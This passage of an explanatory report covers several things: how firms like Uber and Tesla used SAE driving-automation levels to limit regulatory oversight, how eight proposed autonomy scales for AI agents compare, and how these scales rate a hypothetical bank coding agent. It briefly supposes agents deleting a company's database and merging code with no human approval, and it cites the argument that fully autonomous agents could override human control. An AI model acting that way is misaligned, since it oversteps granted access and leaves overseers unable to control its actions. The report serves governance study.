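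California has stopped new editions of SAE's J3016 from automatically changing its legal definitions. Its old testing rules referred to J3016 "as may be revised", which could have allowed this. California DMV (2025) proposed deleting those words, and the final rules refer only to the April 2021 edition. NHTSA's order cites the same edition. SAE's September 2026 revision therefore changed neither California's definitions nor NHTSA's, and companies must keep using the 2021 text for permits and crash reports until the regulators decide otherwise.

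## How have companies used the driving levels to their advantage?

A carmaker that calls its system Level 2 needs no autonomous-vehicle permit in California and has fewer crashes to report to NHTSA. The same carmaker may want customers and investors to believe that the car drives itself. Uber tried to avoid the stricter rules while promoting its cars as self-driving in 2016, and Tesla has tried to do the same since 2020.

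### Uber in San Francisco

Uber launched a self-driving pilot in San Francisco on 14 December 2016 without applying for a testing permit. The DMV's chief counsel wrote the same day, threatening legal action unless the company stopped the pilot and applied for a permit. Two days later Anthony Levandowski, a vice president at Uber, told reporters that the cars would stay on the road.

At the time, California law defined an autonomous vehicle as one that could drive "without the active physical control or monitoring of a natural person". Levandowski argued that Uber's cars could not do this, according to Fortune's *Uber Fires Back at California DMV in Self-Driving Car Spat* (2016). Each car had a driver and an engineer in the front seats, ready to take over at a construction zone or on a left turn across traffic. He compared the cars to Teslas running Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system,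 and said that thousands of cars in the Bay Area used such technology without a permit.

Read literally, the definition supported Uber, because it described what a car could do and these cars still needed supervision. But on that reading, a company wouldn't need a testing permit until its cars could operate without test drivers, and by then most of the testing would be over. The comparison with Autopilot also left out that Uber was building a car that would eventually need no driver.

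The DMV revoked the registrations of 16 Uber cars on 21 December, and Uber took them off the city's streets. A permit would not have been hard to get. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Uber vs. California*, the DMV's director offered to help personally with a review that could take as little as three days. Uber objected more to the conditions, since permit holders had to report crashes and every time a driver took control, and the reports became public. Twenty other companies, including Google and Tesla, had already accepted those conditions. Levandowski denied that Uber was trying to avoid disclosing accidents.

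The dispute depended on the state's definition, not on SAE's J3016. J3016 would have helped Uber less, because clause 8.2 classifies a prototype by the finished product its maker intends. California's testing rules now do the same.

Uber gave up its self-driving programme after a fatal crash in Arizona and a lawsuit over trade secrets. *Uber Begins Driverless Robotaxi Tests In Bay Area* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that the company returned to the Bay Area in November 2026, this time with driverless tests.

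### What Tesla told the DMV

Tesla had a testing permit, but it classed the software in its customers' cars as driver assistance, which did not require one. In late 2020, some customers were trying a feature that steered through city streets, part of a $10,000 option called Full Self-Driving. The DMV had been asking Tesla about the technology since late 2019. In a November 2020 letter, Tesla listed things the software could not recognise or respond to, including road debris, emergency vehicles, construction zones and bad weather.

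A follow-up letter in December said that even after Tesla released the feature to all customers, it "will continue to be an SAE Level 2, advanced driver-assistance feature", according to Axios' *Tesla says "Full Self-Driving" software doesn't actually make cars autonomous*. A month later Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said on an earnings call that he was confident the company could achieve full autonomy as soon as that year. Los Angeles Times' *Tesla engineer told California DMV that Elon Musk overstated self-driving capability* compares his claims with what Tesla's staff told the regulator.

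DMV officials asked about the difference on a call with Tesla on 9 March 2021. The DMV later released its memo of the call to PlainSite, a legal transparency website (California DMV, 2021). When the officials asked CJ Moore, a director of Autopilot software, about Musk's prediction of Level 5, he said it did "not match engineering reality". The quotation comes from the note-taker's summary and may not be Moore's own words. Tesla's representatives said the company was "firmly in L2" and that Musk was extrapolating from the rate of improvement.

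According to the memo, the cars would have to go one or two million miles between driver interactions before Tesla could move to higher levels. The 824 cars in the pilot had driven about 153,000 miles in total with the feature, too few to demonstrate such reliability even if no driver had ever touched the controls. Tesla's threshold for when it might stop relying on drivers was sensible, but J3016 contains no mileage test, so the company had set the threshold itself and could lower it.

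The Level 2 label fitted Tesla's product as it stood, because Tesla told drivers to supervise and the software could not handle a construction zone. It is harder to say whether customers were really testing an early version of a driverless system, in which case clause 8.2 would put it at Level 4. Tesla declared in its December letter that the finished feature would also be Level 2, but Musk's statements suggested otherwise, and he was the person best placed to decide what the company was trying to build.

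The DMV did not challenge Tesla's Level 2 classification. In a letter of 21 April 2021, it noted the classification "notwithstanding other public messaging" and Tesla's promise to seek permits if the company developed anything at Level 3 or above. It also encouraged Tesla to communicate more clearly with customers and warned that misunderstanding the technology's limits could have "tragic consequences".

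### The Level 2 loophole and "Level 2+"

In the Streetsblog USA op-ed *We're Using The Wrong Tools To Educate Drivers About Vehicle Automation*, Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University describes companies that test Level 3, 4 or 5 technology on public roads and try to escape oversight by pointing to the human driver on board. Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, calls this the "Level 2 loophole". He also accuses the car industry of writing J3016 with enough "ambiguity and wiggle room" to make it easy to game.

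In *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman explains why outsiders struggle to challenge a manufacturer's claim about its car's level. A Level 4 test car and a Level 2 car both have a person watching the automation and ready to intervene. The difference, he writes, is "essentially in the mind of the manufacturer". A Level 2 car could drive coast to coast without any help and still be Level 2 if its maker designed it for a human supervisor.

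J3016 supports Koopman's criticism only in part. Clause 8.2 clearly rules out calling a Level 4 prototype Level 2, and an industry committee trying to protect the loophole would be unlikely to have included that rule, so Koopman's claim about motive is less convincing. But Koopman is right about the effect, because the rule depends on the manufacturer's intent and regulators have little evidence with which to apply it.

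He also imagines a company that has one remote supervisor watching ten driverless cars and calls them all Level 2. That label would be hard to defend under J3016, because nobody can watch the road for ten cars at once.

"Level 2+" is an informal label for features that do more than follow a lane and keep a distance from the car ahead, such as stopping at red lights and turning at junctions. Koopman notes that the "+" is still used even though J3016 bans in-between levels. The label suggests to buyers that the car is almost Level 3, but the driver has the same duty to supervise as in a basic Level 2 car.

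That duty becomes harder to perform as the software improves. Koopman gives the example of a car that stops correctly at 999 stop signs in a row, then runs the thousandth. Hardly any driver will be ready to brake at that point, whereas a driver whose car missed half the signs would be watching for every one. He wants Level 2 cars to monitor their drivers' attention and to stop safely if a driver becomes unresponsive.

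SAE's objection to in-between levels is therefore sound for drivers. But J3016 puts both a system that drives across a city and one that follows a motorway lane in Level 2, and a regulator deciding which products to inspect has good reason to treat them differently.

Koopman has proposed several remedies. In *Regulating Automated Vehicles with Human Drivers* (2021), he suggested leaving ordinary "cruise control" automation to conventional rules and holding test vehicles to SAE's separate guidance on road testing. More recently, he has argued that regulators should treat any car as autonomous if someone can control its motion remotely, whatever level its maker claims. Regulators can check for a remote connection far more easily than for the maker's intent, but the test might also catch some ordinary cars, such as those that owners can move out of a garage with a phone.

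He would drop the levels entirely for the public and instead use categories based on who is responsible for driving, for driving safely and for other safety matters. The owner of a car with a city-driving feature would learn that the car does the driving but that the owner is still responsible for its safety. This is clearer than a number, but it would do less to help regulators, because a manufacturer could still say that the human is responsible and so choose the category with the lightest duties.

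### Breaking the standard, using it and ignoring it

"Gaming the levels" covers several practices that need different remedies. J3016 sets no requirements, but a company can misapply its definitions, for example by selling a "Level 2+" product or calling a Level 4 prototype Level 2. Uber's position in 2016 would probably have been another example if the company had stated it in SAE's terms.

A company can also stay outside a rule by applying J3016 correctly. Tesla appears to have done this in its letters to the California DMV, which described a supervised system as Level 2, a level for which the state required no permit. If Tesla described its intentions honestly, the label was accurate, and changing the outcome would require changing the permit rule.

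SAE discourages the term "self-driving" because, as Koopman quotes it, the meaning "can vary based on unstated assumptions". Tesla still used the term to advertise a product that it classified as Level 2 when writing to regulators. The state had the power to act against this advertising, which the SAE committee lacked.

### California's case against the names

From May 2021, Tesla's website advertised "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" and described a system designed for trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". Five months earlier, Tesla had told the DMV that the driver would remain responsible even after the full release.

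According to California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), the department filed accusations against Tesla's manufacturer and dealer licences in November 2023. Tesla then changed "Full Self-Driving Capability" to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". An administrative law judge heard the case over five days in July 2025, concluded that both original names were misleading and violated state law, and proposed suspending both licences for 30 days.

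The DMV adopted those findings on 16 December 2025 but reduced the penalty. It permanently stayed the suspension of Tesla's manufacturer licence and gave the company 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" or lose its dealer licence for 30 days. Tesla phased out the Autopilot brand and made clear when Full Self-Driving needs a driver's supervision, and the DMV did not carry out the suspension, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026).

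The state corrected the advertising, but its decision came more than four and a half years after the first of those advertisements. Stopping Uber had taken a week. The DMV could revoke Uber's 16 registrations by itself, while the case against Tesla needed a hearing about what ordinary people understand a name to mean. Tesla also kept most of the name, which American customers now see as "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

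The Level 2 label did not protect Tesla from safety investigations, because NHTSA can find a defect in a car without disputing its level. EVXL's *Tesla's California "Robotaxi" Is a Limo Service, State Regulator Confirms* (2026) reports that in March 2026 NHTSA upgraded one of its inquiries into Full Self-Driving to the last stage before it can demand a recall. The inquiry covers about 3.2 million vehicles. In nine crashes, one of them fatal, the system had failed to detect that glare, fog or dust was impairing its cameras, or to warn the driver.

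### A new name for Europe

European governments had more influence over the name because Tesla needs their approval before it can offer the system. In April 2026, Dutch regulators approved a more restrictive version than the American one and stated that "a vehicle with FSD Supervised is not self-driving". In October, Tesla began calling the system "Tesla Assisted Driving" on its European websites but kept the old name for the same technology on its American site.

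Governments also got Tesla to change the system itself. Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026) reports that France and Germany were among the countries that pressed Tesla over speed and driver monitoring. Tesla tightened the monitoring and cut the amount by which a car may exceed the posted limit from 50% to 10%, which lowers the maximum on a 50 km/h road from 75 km/h to 55 km/h.

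In *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026), the European Transport Safety Council objected in April that a committee meeting behind closed doors could allow hands-off driving in cities across the EU based on one country's approval. Nearly a dozen more countries have since approved Tesla's system, though most are small.

The EU's member states were due to consider the system in November, but the European Commission told Reuters that the meeting would move to 15 December 2026 (The Star, *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech*, 2026). Approval requires votes from at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. France announced on 4 December that it would vote in favour. A rejection would cancel the national approvals, including the Dutch one. Jakobi reports in *Tesla Assisted Driving* that the Commission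 has also confirmed that Tesla must make further safety changes before receiving EU-wide approval.

### Level 2 in California, Level 4 in Texas

Tesla sells rides in the San Francisco Bay Area under the name "Robotaxi", with a person in the driver's seat. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses taxi-like services, classifies them as chauffeured rides. "Tesla is not operating an autonomous vehicle service," CPUC deputy executive director Pat Tsen said in March 2026. Tesla has the same type of permit as a limousine company, according to Electrek's *California regulator confirms Tesla is 'not operating an autonomous vehicle service'* (2026).

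Waymo, which runs cars with nobody at the wheel, must give the CPUC data on every trip, including miles travelled and any stop where a car is stuck for more than two minutes. The CPUC publishes much of this data each quarter. Tesla reports none of it. Tsen said that the person in a Tesla is "the driver", not a "safety driver". But Tesla's own app used "safety driver" for its California rides, a term that normally refers to someone who supervises a prototype of a driverless car.

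In a February 2026 filing, Tesla told the California Public Utilities Commission that its services in Austin and the Bay Area ran on a Level 2 system, with drivers in the cars and remote operators as support. It argued that it should still be able to use the words "driverless", "self-driving" and "Robotaxi". Electrek reports that Tesla also claimed its layers of human supervision were more reliable than Waymo's driverless system, citing the San Francisco blackout of December 2025.

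Waymo had asked the CPUC for more transparency, while Tesla called the extension of quarterly reporting to Level 2 ride services "burdensome". Tsen compared Tesla's service to an Uber driver using the same software in a private car, and Tesla has a point about consistency, since that driver files no such reports. But Tesla makes the software, runs the fleet and sells the rides as a robotaxi service, so it already holds the data and could report it much more easily than an individual driver could.

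The classification may change. CPUC commissioner Matthew Baker issued a proposed decision on autonomous ride services on 4 September 2026, but it has no legal effect unless the full Commission approves it (California Public Utilities Commission, 2026). Tesla has only an entry-level DMV permit for testing with a person in the driver's seat, and it had reported no autonomous test miles in California since 2019, according to an early-2026 CBT News report.

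Tesla is authorised to operate driverless vehicles in Texas. Since 28 May 2026, companies have needed state authorisation to carry passengers or goods without a human driver, and the vehicle must be capable of Level 4 or 5 under the April 2021 edition of J3016. Texas DMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program* explains that applicants acknowledge a written statement that, among other things, the vehicle can obey traffic laws and reach a minimal risk condition if the automation fails. Authorisation is free and lasts until the department revokes it. EVMagz reports that Tesla Robotaxi, LLC certified itself for Level 4 and appeared on the state's list the day enforcement began.

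Tesla received its Level 4 authorisation in Texas only three and a half months after describing its Austin service as Level 2. The two labels do not necessarily conflict, because a level applies to a particular feature, Tesla may have changed the software, and an authorisation permits driverless trips without proving that every car makes them. Still, each label helped Tesla under state rules, since Level 2 spared it from reporting in California and Level 4 let it remove the driver in Texas.

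In August 2026, Nevada's transportation authority approved Tesla to operate up to 5,000 "fully autonomous" vehicles around Las Vegas during the first year of its permit, compared with 1,000 for Waymo, according to the Nevada Department of Business & Industry's *Nevada Transportation Authority Approves Autonomous Vehicle Network Applications* (2026). Unlike Texas, Nevada also approved the conditions in which each company's cars may operate.

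### Which step failed?

Uber wrongly classified its cars as falling outside California's definition of an autonomous vehicle, and the state corrected the company because it had the power to take the cars off the road. The definition contributed to the problem because it covered what a car could do but not what its maker was trying to build. California's Legislature wrote that definition, not Uber or SAE, so public authorship did not prevent a self-serving reading.

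Tesla's ride service in California shows a problem with the reporting rules the state attached to the driving levels. California requires detailed reporting at Level 3 and above but almost none at Level 2, so companies benefit from the lower label. J3016 defines the levels clearly, and Level 2 is a reasonable label for a car whose driver must supervise it. The CPUC could remove much of the benefit without changing J3016 by requiring reports from any company that sells rides in its own partly automated cars.

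Verification was the weakest step in the DMV's dealings with Tesla in 2021 and is weak in Texas now. Neither the DMV nor Texas ran its own tests before accepting the label. The DMV learned that Musk's prediction was unrealistic by asking an engineer, who happened to answer frankly. Texas accepts a company's statement in advance and steps in only if the cars prove dangerous.

Makers of AI agents would have a similar incentive if a law put heavy duties on agents that act alone and none on agents that ask for approval. Northgate could keep its coding agent in the lighter category by having someone at the bank click "approve" on each change. But if the agent were right hundreds of times in a row, that person would probably stop reading the changes before approving them.

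## How do the autonomy scales proposed for AI agents differ?

Researchers, think tanks and companies have proposed at least eight scales that cover AI agents. The scales are partly based on each other and on SAE's, but they sort agents by different properties, so the same number can describe very different products. Some scales count human approvals, while on others the level depends on how the software works or how capable the model is. If someone at the bank clicks "approve" without reading, that click keeps Northgate's coding agent at a lower level only on a scale that counts approvals.

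### The user's role and the AI's role

Feng and colleagues sort agents into five levels by what the user does. To show that a developer can choose the level, they describe one agent at all five levels, with the same model and tools each time. The agent writes a report on how generative AI has affected the American economy.

- Level 1, user as operator: the user plans the work and the agent helps on request, for example by summarising a document.
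- Level 2, user as collaborator: the two divide up a plan and work in parallel. The user can edit the agent's work or take it over at any time.
- Level 3, user as consultant: the agent plans and does most of the work but asks for the user's expertise and preferences. The user can request changes but may have no way to take over.
- Level 4, user as approver: the agent contacts the user only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants approval for a consequential action.
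- Level 5, user as observer: the agent does everything. The user can read its logs and switch it off, but can't otherwise intervene.

The difference between Levels 3 and 4 is fairly subtle. A Level 3 agent asks what kind of report the user wants, while a Level 4 agent proposes a bulleted summary and waits for a yes or no.

In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2024), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind named their autonomy levels after the AI's role. Level 0 involves no AI. At Level 1, the AI is a tool that automates small parts of a task under a human's full control. At Level 2, it is a consultant, with a substantial role but only when a human calls on it. At Level 3, it is a collaborator that works with the human as an equal. At Level 4, it is an expert that drives the work while the human gives guidance or handles some parts. At Level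 5, it is an agent, which they define as fully autonomous.

At Level 2 of the DeepMind scale, the "consultant" is the AI, which advises the user, while at Level 3 of Feng's scale it is the user, who advises the AI. A buyer who asked for a "consultant-level" agent could get either kind.

Morris and colleagues published this autonomy scale alongside a separate one for capability. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) summarises the capability scale for general systems, in which a system is "emerging" if it performs like an unskilled human, "competent" if it matches the median skilled adult on most tasks, "expert" at the 90th percentile, "virtuoso" at the 99th and "superhuman" if it outperforms everyone. "Expert" is Level 3 on the capability scale but Level 4 on the autonomy scale.

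Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind treat capability as unlocking higher levels of autonomy. Feng and colleagues at the University of Washington object that a very capable agent can be useful at any level, and that a weak one can run alone if its task is simple enough. The two groups disagree less than this suggests, because Morris and colleagues also accept that people may want a capable system to stay at a low level. But they had different purposes. Google DeepMind was charting progress towards systems it is trying to build, which makes Level 5 look like the goal. The University of Washington researchers don't sell agents, and they wanted developers to choose a level deliberately.

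### Liability and control of the program

*An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), by Soder, Smakman and colleagues at the European think tank interface and the Ada Lovelace Institute, proposes a five-level scale to help courts decide who should pay when an agent causes harm. An agent's level depends on how general its tasks are, who decides when and how it acts, and which tools and environments it can reach. Agents at Levels 1 and 2 do narrow tasks under substantial oversight. Those at Levels 3 and 4 make more advanced decisions, and a Level 5 agent decides and acts with minimal human involvement.

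More responsibility moves from the user to the developer as the level rises. The brief is inconsistent about where this shift begins, which is an important problem because the scale is meant to allocate liability. The executive summary puts the start at Level 3, but the main text puts it at Level 4 and treats users as the more natural targets for liability through Level 3.

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) defines five levels of autonomy by how much the model controls which steps a program runs and in what order.

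- Simple processor: the program displays the model's output, which has no effect on what happens next.
- Router: the model picks between paths that a programmer wrote.
- Tool call: the model chooses a function and the inputs to give it.
- Multi-step agent: the model decides whether to continue and what to do next.
- Fully autonomous agent: the model writes new code and runs it.

The paper marks these levels with zero to four stars. An engineer with access to the source code could usually tell them apart without asking what the maker intended, which is an advantage over J3016. However, the user's role barely affects the rating. A multi-step agent would have the same number of stars whether it asked permission before every step or never asked.

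The four researchers work at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and publishes tools for building agents. They conclude that nobody should build agents at the top level, a position that does little to promote the company's tools. They argue that a system with complete freedom to write and run code could override human control.

### Two scales from industry

Jim Reavis is chief executive of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association that publishes security frameworks. In *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI* (2026), he proposes six levels and deliberately copies the structure of J3016. He sorts agents mainly by what a human has to authorise.

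- Level 0, no autonomy: the AI gives information and humans take every action.
- Level 1, assisted: a human approves each action before the AI performs it.
- Level 2, supervised: a human approves a plan or batch, and the AI carries it out.
- Level 3, conditional: the AI acts freely within set boundaries, such as expenses up to $1,000, and asks a human about anything beyond them.
- Level 4, high autonomy: the AI works across a broad area while humans watch for anomalies.
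- Level 5, full autonomy: the AI sets its own goals and may modify its own behaviour.

Reavis calls the scale an invitation to a conversation and says he isn't sure the idea is worth developing. He would also like the levels to help companies choose controls from the Alliance's existing catalogue. The Alliance would gain if companies adopted the scale, but the levels are still the most practical of the eight for a security team, because each one corresponds to a mechanism that engineers can build. Reavis insists on such mechanisms, and considers a policy that limits an AI to development systems meaningless if the AI has working access to production.

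OpenAI's scale, by contrast, measures capability. Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that the company had shown its staff five stages of progress towards human-level AI: chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and organisations. A reasoner solves problems as well as an educated human, an innovator helps to invent things, and an "organisation" can do the work of one. An agent doesn't drop to a lower stage because its owner makes it ask permission. OpenAI can use the stages to show staff and investors how far it has come, but a customer can learn almost nothing from them about supervision.

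| Level | Feng and colleagues: the user is | Morris and colleagues: the AI is | Mitchell and colleagues (stars) | Reavis | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | Absent | Simple processor | No autonomy | – |
| 1 | Operator | Tool | Router | Assisted | Chatbots |
| 2 | Collaborator | Consultant | Tool call | Supervised | Reasoners |
| 3 | Consultant | Collaborator | Multi-step agent | Conditional | Agents |
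| 4 | Approver | Expert | Fully autonomous agent | High autonomy | Innovators |
| 5 | Observer | Agent | – | Full autonomy | Organisations |

Even "agent" moves around. It is the highest level for Morris and colleagues and the middle one for OpenAI.

### Profiles instead of a single level

Two groups do not rate agents with a single number. Kasirzadeh, of Carnegie Mellon University, and Gabriel, of Google DeepMind, rate an agent from 0 to 5 on each of four dimensions. Autonomy is the agent's independence from the person or people it acts for. Efficacy is how much the agent can change its environment, and it counts for more in a physical environment than in a simulated one. The other two dimensions are the complexity of the goals the agent can pursue and the range of tasks it can do.

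| Level | Autonomy (A) | Efficacy (E) | Goal complexity (GC) | Generality (G) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as the principal dictates | Only observes | No goal | No task |
| 1 | Does one task; principal directly oversees the rest | Constrained impact, simulated environment | One goal, pursued fairly directly | One task |
| 2 | Does a range of tasks; principal stays ready to take control | Intermediate impact, simulated; or constrained, mediated | One goal, through a more complex sequence | Closely related tasks |
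| 3 | Does most tasks; principal gives input on critical decisions | Comprehensive impact, simulated; intermediate, mediated; or constrained, physical | Splits a goal into subgoals | Several different domains |
| 4 | Does all tasks in certain circumstances; principal oversees the rest | Comprehensive impact, mediated; or intermediate, physical | Balances and sequences many subgoals | Most human cognitive domains |
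| 5 | Does all tasks without oversight | Comprehensive impact, physical environment | Generates its own goals and interprets vague ones | All human cognitive tasks |

Their examples show that an autonomy rating alone doesn't capture what an agent can affect or how many kinds of task it can do. They rate both AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools at A.3. But AlphaGo can affect only a game (E.1) and can do nothing else (G.1), while Claude can operate a computer (E.3) and work in several fields (G.3). They rate a Waymo car as more autonomous than Claude (A.4) but less general (G.2).

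The efficacy dimension has no category for software agents that act directly on real digital systems. Its environments are simulated, physical or "mediated", where the AI affects the outside world only through human intermediaries. An agent that deletes a company's customer database fits none of these, because the database is real but not a physical object, and the agent deletes it without a human intermediary. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate Claude as acting "primarily" in a mediated environment, with some capacity to act more directly, but a growing share of agents do most of their work directly.

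Porter and colleagues go further with INSYTE, which plots each system on a radar chart with eight dimensions. Most of them are at the University of York, and a few work elsewhere, including at a clinical AI company and a vehicle-engineering firm. The table below abbreviates their levels.

| Dimension | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | All rules written out | Mostly rules | Some rules, mostly learned | Learned from labelled data or closely guided trial and error | Learned from mostly unlabelled data or loosely guided trial and error | Mostly high-level objectives |
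| Adaptiveness | None | One type of change | Several known types, preset tactics | A few foreseen types, some new tactics | Many foreseen types, many new tactics | Unforeseen types too, improving over time |
| Breadth | One task type | Variants of one | A few types | Variants of a few | Many types | Variants of many |
| Depth | One routine step | A few routine steps | A few complex or many routine steps | Many steps, some complex | Many, mostly complex | Many, very complex |
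| Environmental diversity | System is alone | Few elements, negligible interaction | Few elements, few interactions | Many elements or many interactions | Many of both | Unbounded |
| Environmental dynamism (frequency, speed and size of change) | Negligible | All low | One or two medium | All medium | One high | Two or three high |
| Independence from intervention | Needs it continuously | Frequently | Occasionally | Minimally, for long operation only | Occasionally, even for long operation | Never |
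| Independence from oversight | Constant monitoring | Regular checks during work | Checks in exceptional cases | Assessment after each mission | Regular audits | Audits only after incidents |

The most useful idea here for agents is to separate intervention from oversight. A system may rarely need help but still need someone to watch it, perhaps because the law requires it. Porter and colleagues point out that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel combine the two in their autonomy dimension.

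Sixteen researchers and practitioners tried INSYTE on systems such as robotaxis and medical triage tools, and the team clarified the level descriptions after the first seven had finished. Some boundaries between levels are still unclear. For underspecification, Level 1 typically means that rules cover more than two thirds of a system's requirements, and Level 2 that they cover less than a third, so a system with rules for half of them falls between the two levels.

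### One coding agent on eight scales

Suppose Northgate's agent receives a bug report, plans a fix, edits the code and runs the tests by itself. It then asks a developer at the bank for permission to merge the change into the main version of the bank's software. Later the bank stops requiring this permission. The agent still asks for help when it is stuck, and the bank audits the merged changes every month. The ratings below are one reasonable reading of each scale.

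| Scale | Asks before merging | Merges without asking |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | 4 | Between 4 and 5 |
| Morris and colleagues | 4 | 4 or 5 |
| Soder and colleagues | 3 or 4 | 4 |
| Mitchell and colleagues | 4 stars, the maximum | 4 stars |
| Reavis | 3 | 4 |
| OpenAI | 3 | 3 |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, autonomy only | A.3 | A.4 |
| Porter and colleagues, intervention and oversight | 2 and 3 | 4 and 4 |

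Northgate could therefore truthfully advertise its original product as Level 3 or Level 4, depending on which scale it cited. On the OpenAI scale and the one by Mitchell and colleagues, the agent's level stays the same when the bank removes the last human check before its software changes. This makes those scales poor guides to supervision, though they may be useful for other purposes.

The agent gets four stars because it writes and runs code, which exactly matches the table in the Hugging Face paper. In the paper's introduction, however, Mitchell and colleagues define a fully autonomous agent as one that can do this "beyond predefined constraints". Under that definition, an agent that runs its code in an isolated test environment and can't merge alone might get only three stars. The difference matters because Mitchell and colleagues don't want anyone to build four-star agents, which on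 the table's wording would rule out ordinary coding assistants.

Other authors are also wary of their own top levels. Reavis considers Level 5 unfit for any business today, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call full autonomy undesirable unless the system's abilities and effects are tightly limited. Feng and colleagues think the risks of Level 5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases, but can imagine exceptions such as a closed simulation. However, the scales define their top levels differently. A law that banned "the highest level of autonomy" would ban Northgate's agent under one scale but allow it under Reavis's, where the highest level means an AI that sets its own goals.

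Small design choices can also change an agent's level within a single scale. Feng and colleagues put the coding agent Devin at Level 4 and GitHub's Copilot agent at Level 3, based on the versions and demonstrations available in June 2025. If Northgate's merge request has only "yes" and "no" buttons, the developer is an approver. If the developer can reply "use the older library instead" and the agent reworks the fix, the developer is closer to a consultant. Since a developer can normally open and edit the files, the agent could arguably be at Level 2. After the bank turns off the merge request, the agent no longer has the approval step that Level 4 requires, but it still asks for help, which Level 5 excludes.

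### Where the comparison with driving breaks down

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel think the SAE scale for driving automation, J3016, can be "helpfully adapted" to agents in general. Some companies gave NHTSA the wrong level in their crash reports, so Reavis is too generous in praising the scale as a vocabulary that regulators, manufacturers, insurers and consumers all understand. Reavis also credits the scale with making safety controls proportionate to autonomy, but governments, not J3016, introduced those controls.

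The driving levels work as well as they do because every car has the same job, the dynamic driving task, so it is clear what a system must do to perform "all" of it. Agents have no such agreed task. An agent at A.3 does "the majority of tasks", but nobody has said which tasks count, and that choice can change the rating. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate AlphaGo only A.3, even though it chooses every move without help, because people start and end the games, fix technical problems and follow the tournament rules. If the rating had left out those jobs, as SAE left out choosing a destination, it would have been higher.

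Roads vary, but a car manufacturer can list the conditions in which its driving feature operates. An agent's operating conditions depend on which files, websites and accounts someone has connected to it. Northgate's agent might work on a test project on Monday, then on the bank's payment system on Tuesday after a developer pastes in a new password.

It is also unclear who would count as the driver. At the bank, one developer assigns the bug, another approves the merge, and a security team sets the agent's permissions. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, including another AI agent. In their example, a person asks a chatbot a medical question and the chatbot consults a specialist medical agent, so the chatbot is both an agent and a user. This definition fits how developers build such systems, but it makes the levels a weaker measure of human control. If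 an AI manager approves every merge, the coding agent is still at Level 4 even though no human has approved any of them.

The level can also change partway through a job. Reavis suggests that an agent might normally work at Level 3 but drop automatically to Level 1 if it behaves oddly or during a security incident. SAE solved a milder version of this problem by giving a level to each feature instead of each car. Agents could have a level for each type of action, so that an agent could read files and edit a test copy freely but would have to ask before merging. But a car has a handful of features chosen by its manufacturer, while an agent can have hundreds of tools, and its customers can add more. Reavis leaves open how to allow for this without making the scale unwieldy.

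Agents are easier to supervise than cars in one respect. A Level 3 car can't wait long for its driver to take over, but a coding agent can usually stop before a merge and wait over a weekend for a person to respond. Unlike cars, agents can also request approval for each consequential action, so Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 levels, which include approvals and vetoes, are a closer model than SAE's. The advantage disappears when an agent is partway through a task that is dangerous to leave unfinished, such as moving customer records between databases, and nobody has defined a "minimal risk condition" for that situation.

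Soder and colleagues draw on British law rather than J3016 itself. They acknowledge that cars differ from agents in putting lives directly at risk, operating in a more bounded setting and, when self-driving, needing an authorisation in Britain that agents don't. They also say the British Acts use a classification based on levels of autonomy, but the 2024 Act's self-driving test is pass or fail. That makes the test a better precedent for one legal threshold, above which responsibility changes, than for a five-step scale.

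### The case for a single number

Porter and colleagues object that a single level lumps unrelated characteristics together and can hide risk. A company might play down the danger by calling its system "just" Level 1 or 2, even if the system works in a fast-changing environment where its operator would struggle to keep it safe. Their eight INSYTE dimensions would reveal that danger, but they allow about 1.7 million combinations of levels, too many to write a rule for each. A bank deciding whether to switch on Northgate's agent needs a yes or a no, and INSYTE doesn't rank its dimensions, so two managers could reach opposite decisions from the same chart.

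A single number makes that decision simpler and easier to enforce. Reavis suggests that a business owner could approve a Level 1 system, while Level 2 would need a manager and the security team, Level 3 a formal review board, and Level 4 an executive who accepts the risk in writing. Reviews would also become more frequent, from perhaps once a year at Level 1 to once a week at Level 4. Few companies could run this approval process with radar charts. Porter and colleagues themselves accept that levels of autonomy have helped people in different fields compare systems and plan their development.

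A numeric score is also easier to dispute than a specific claim about what an agent does. If Northgate says its agent always asks before merging and the bank finds a merged change that nobody approved, the claim is false. It would be much harder to prove that the agent deserves a 4 instead of a 3 for adaptiveness.

These arguments favour a number that measures one thing. A level that mixes supervision with capability, or with the range of an agent's tasks, has the faults that Porter and colleagues describe. Feng's scale and most of Reavis's avoid this mixing, since they mainly record when a human has to be involved. Reavis doesn't rely on the level alone, and proposes a table that matches controls to both the level and the type of action, because a Level 3 agent that makes easily reversible changes is much less dangerous than one that moves money. Northgate could pair its level with limits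 on use, much as SAE pairs a driving level with operating conditions. A label such as "Level 4 on Feng's scale, for the bank's internal website, with no access to payments or customer data" is still short enough to put in a contract.

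## What have standards bodies and governments defined for agents so far?

Northgate can choose among eight scales from researchers, think tanks and companies, and the official alternatives are coarser. ISO and IEC have published six levels of automation for AI systems in general. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) sorts agents into three groups by the human's role, in advice that it plans to replace. The US standards agency NIST has an initiative for agents but has concentrated on security and identity. All of this work is voluntary, so Northgate doesn't have to give its agent an official level.

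### Six levels of automation from ISO and IEC

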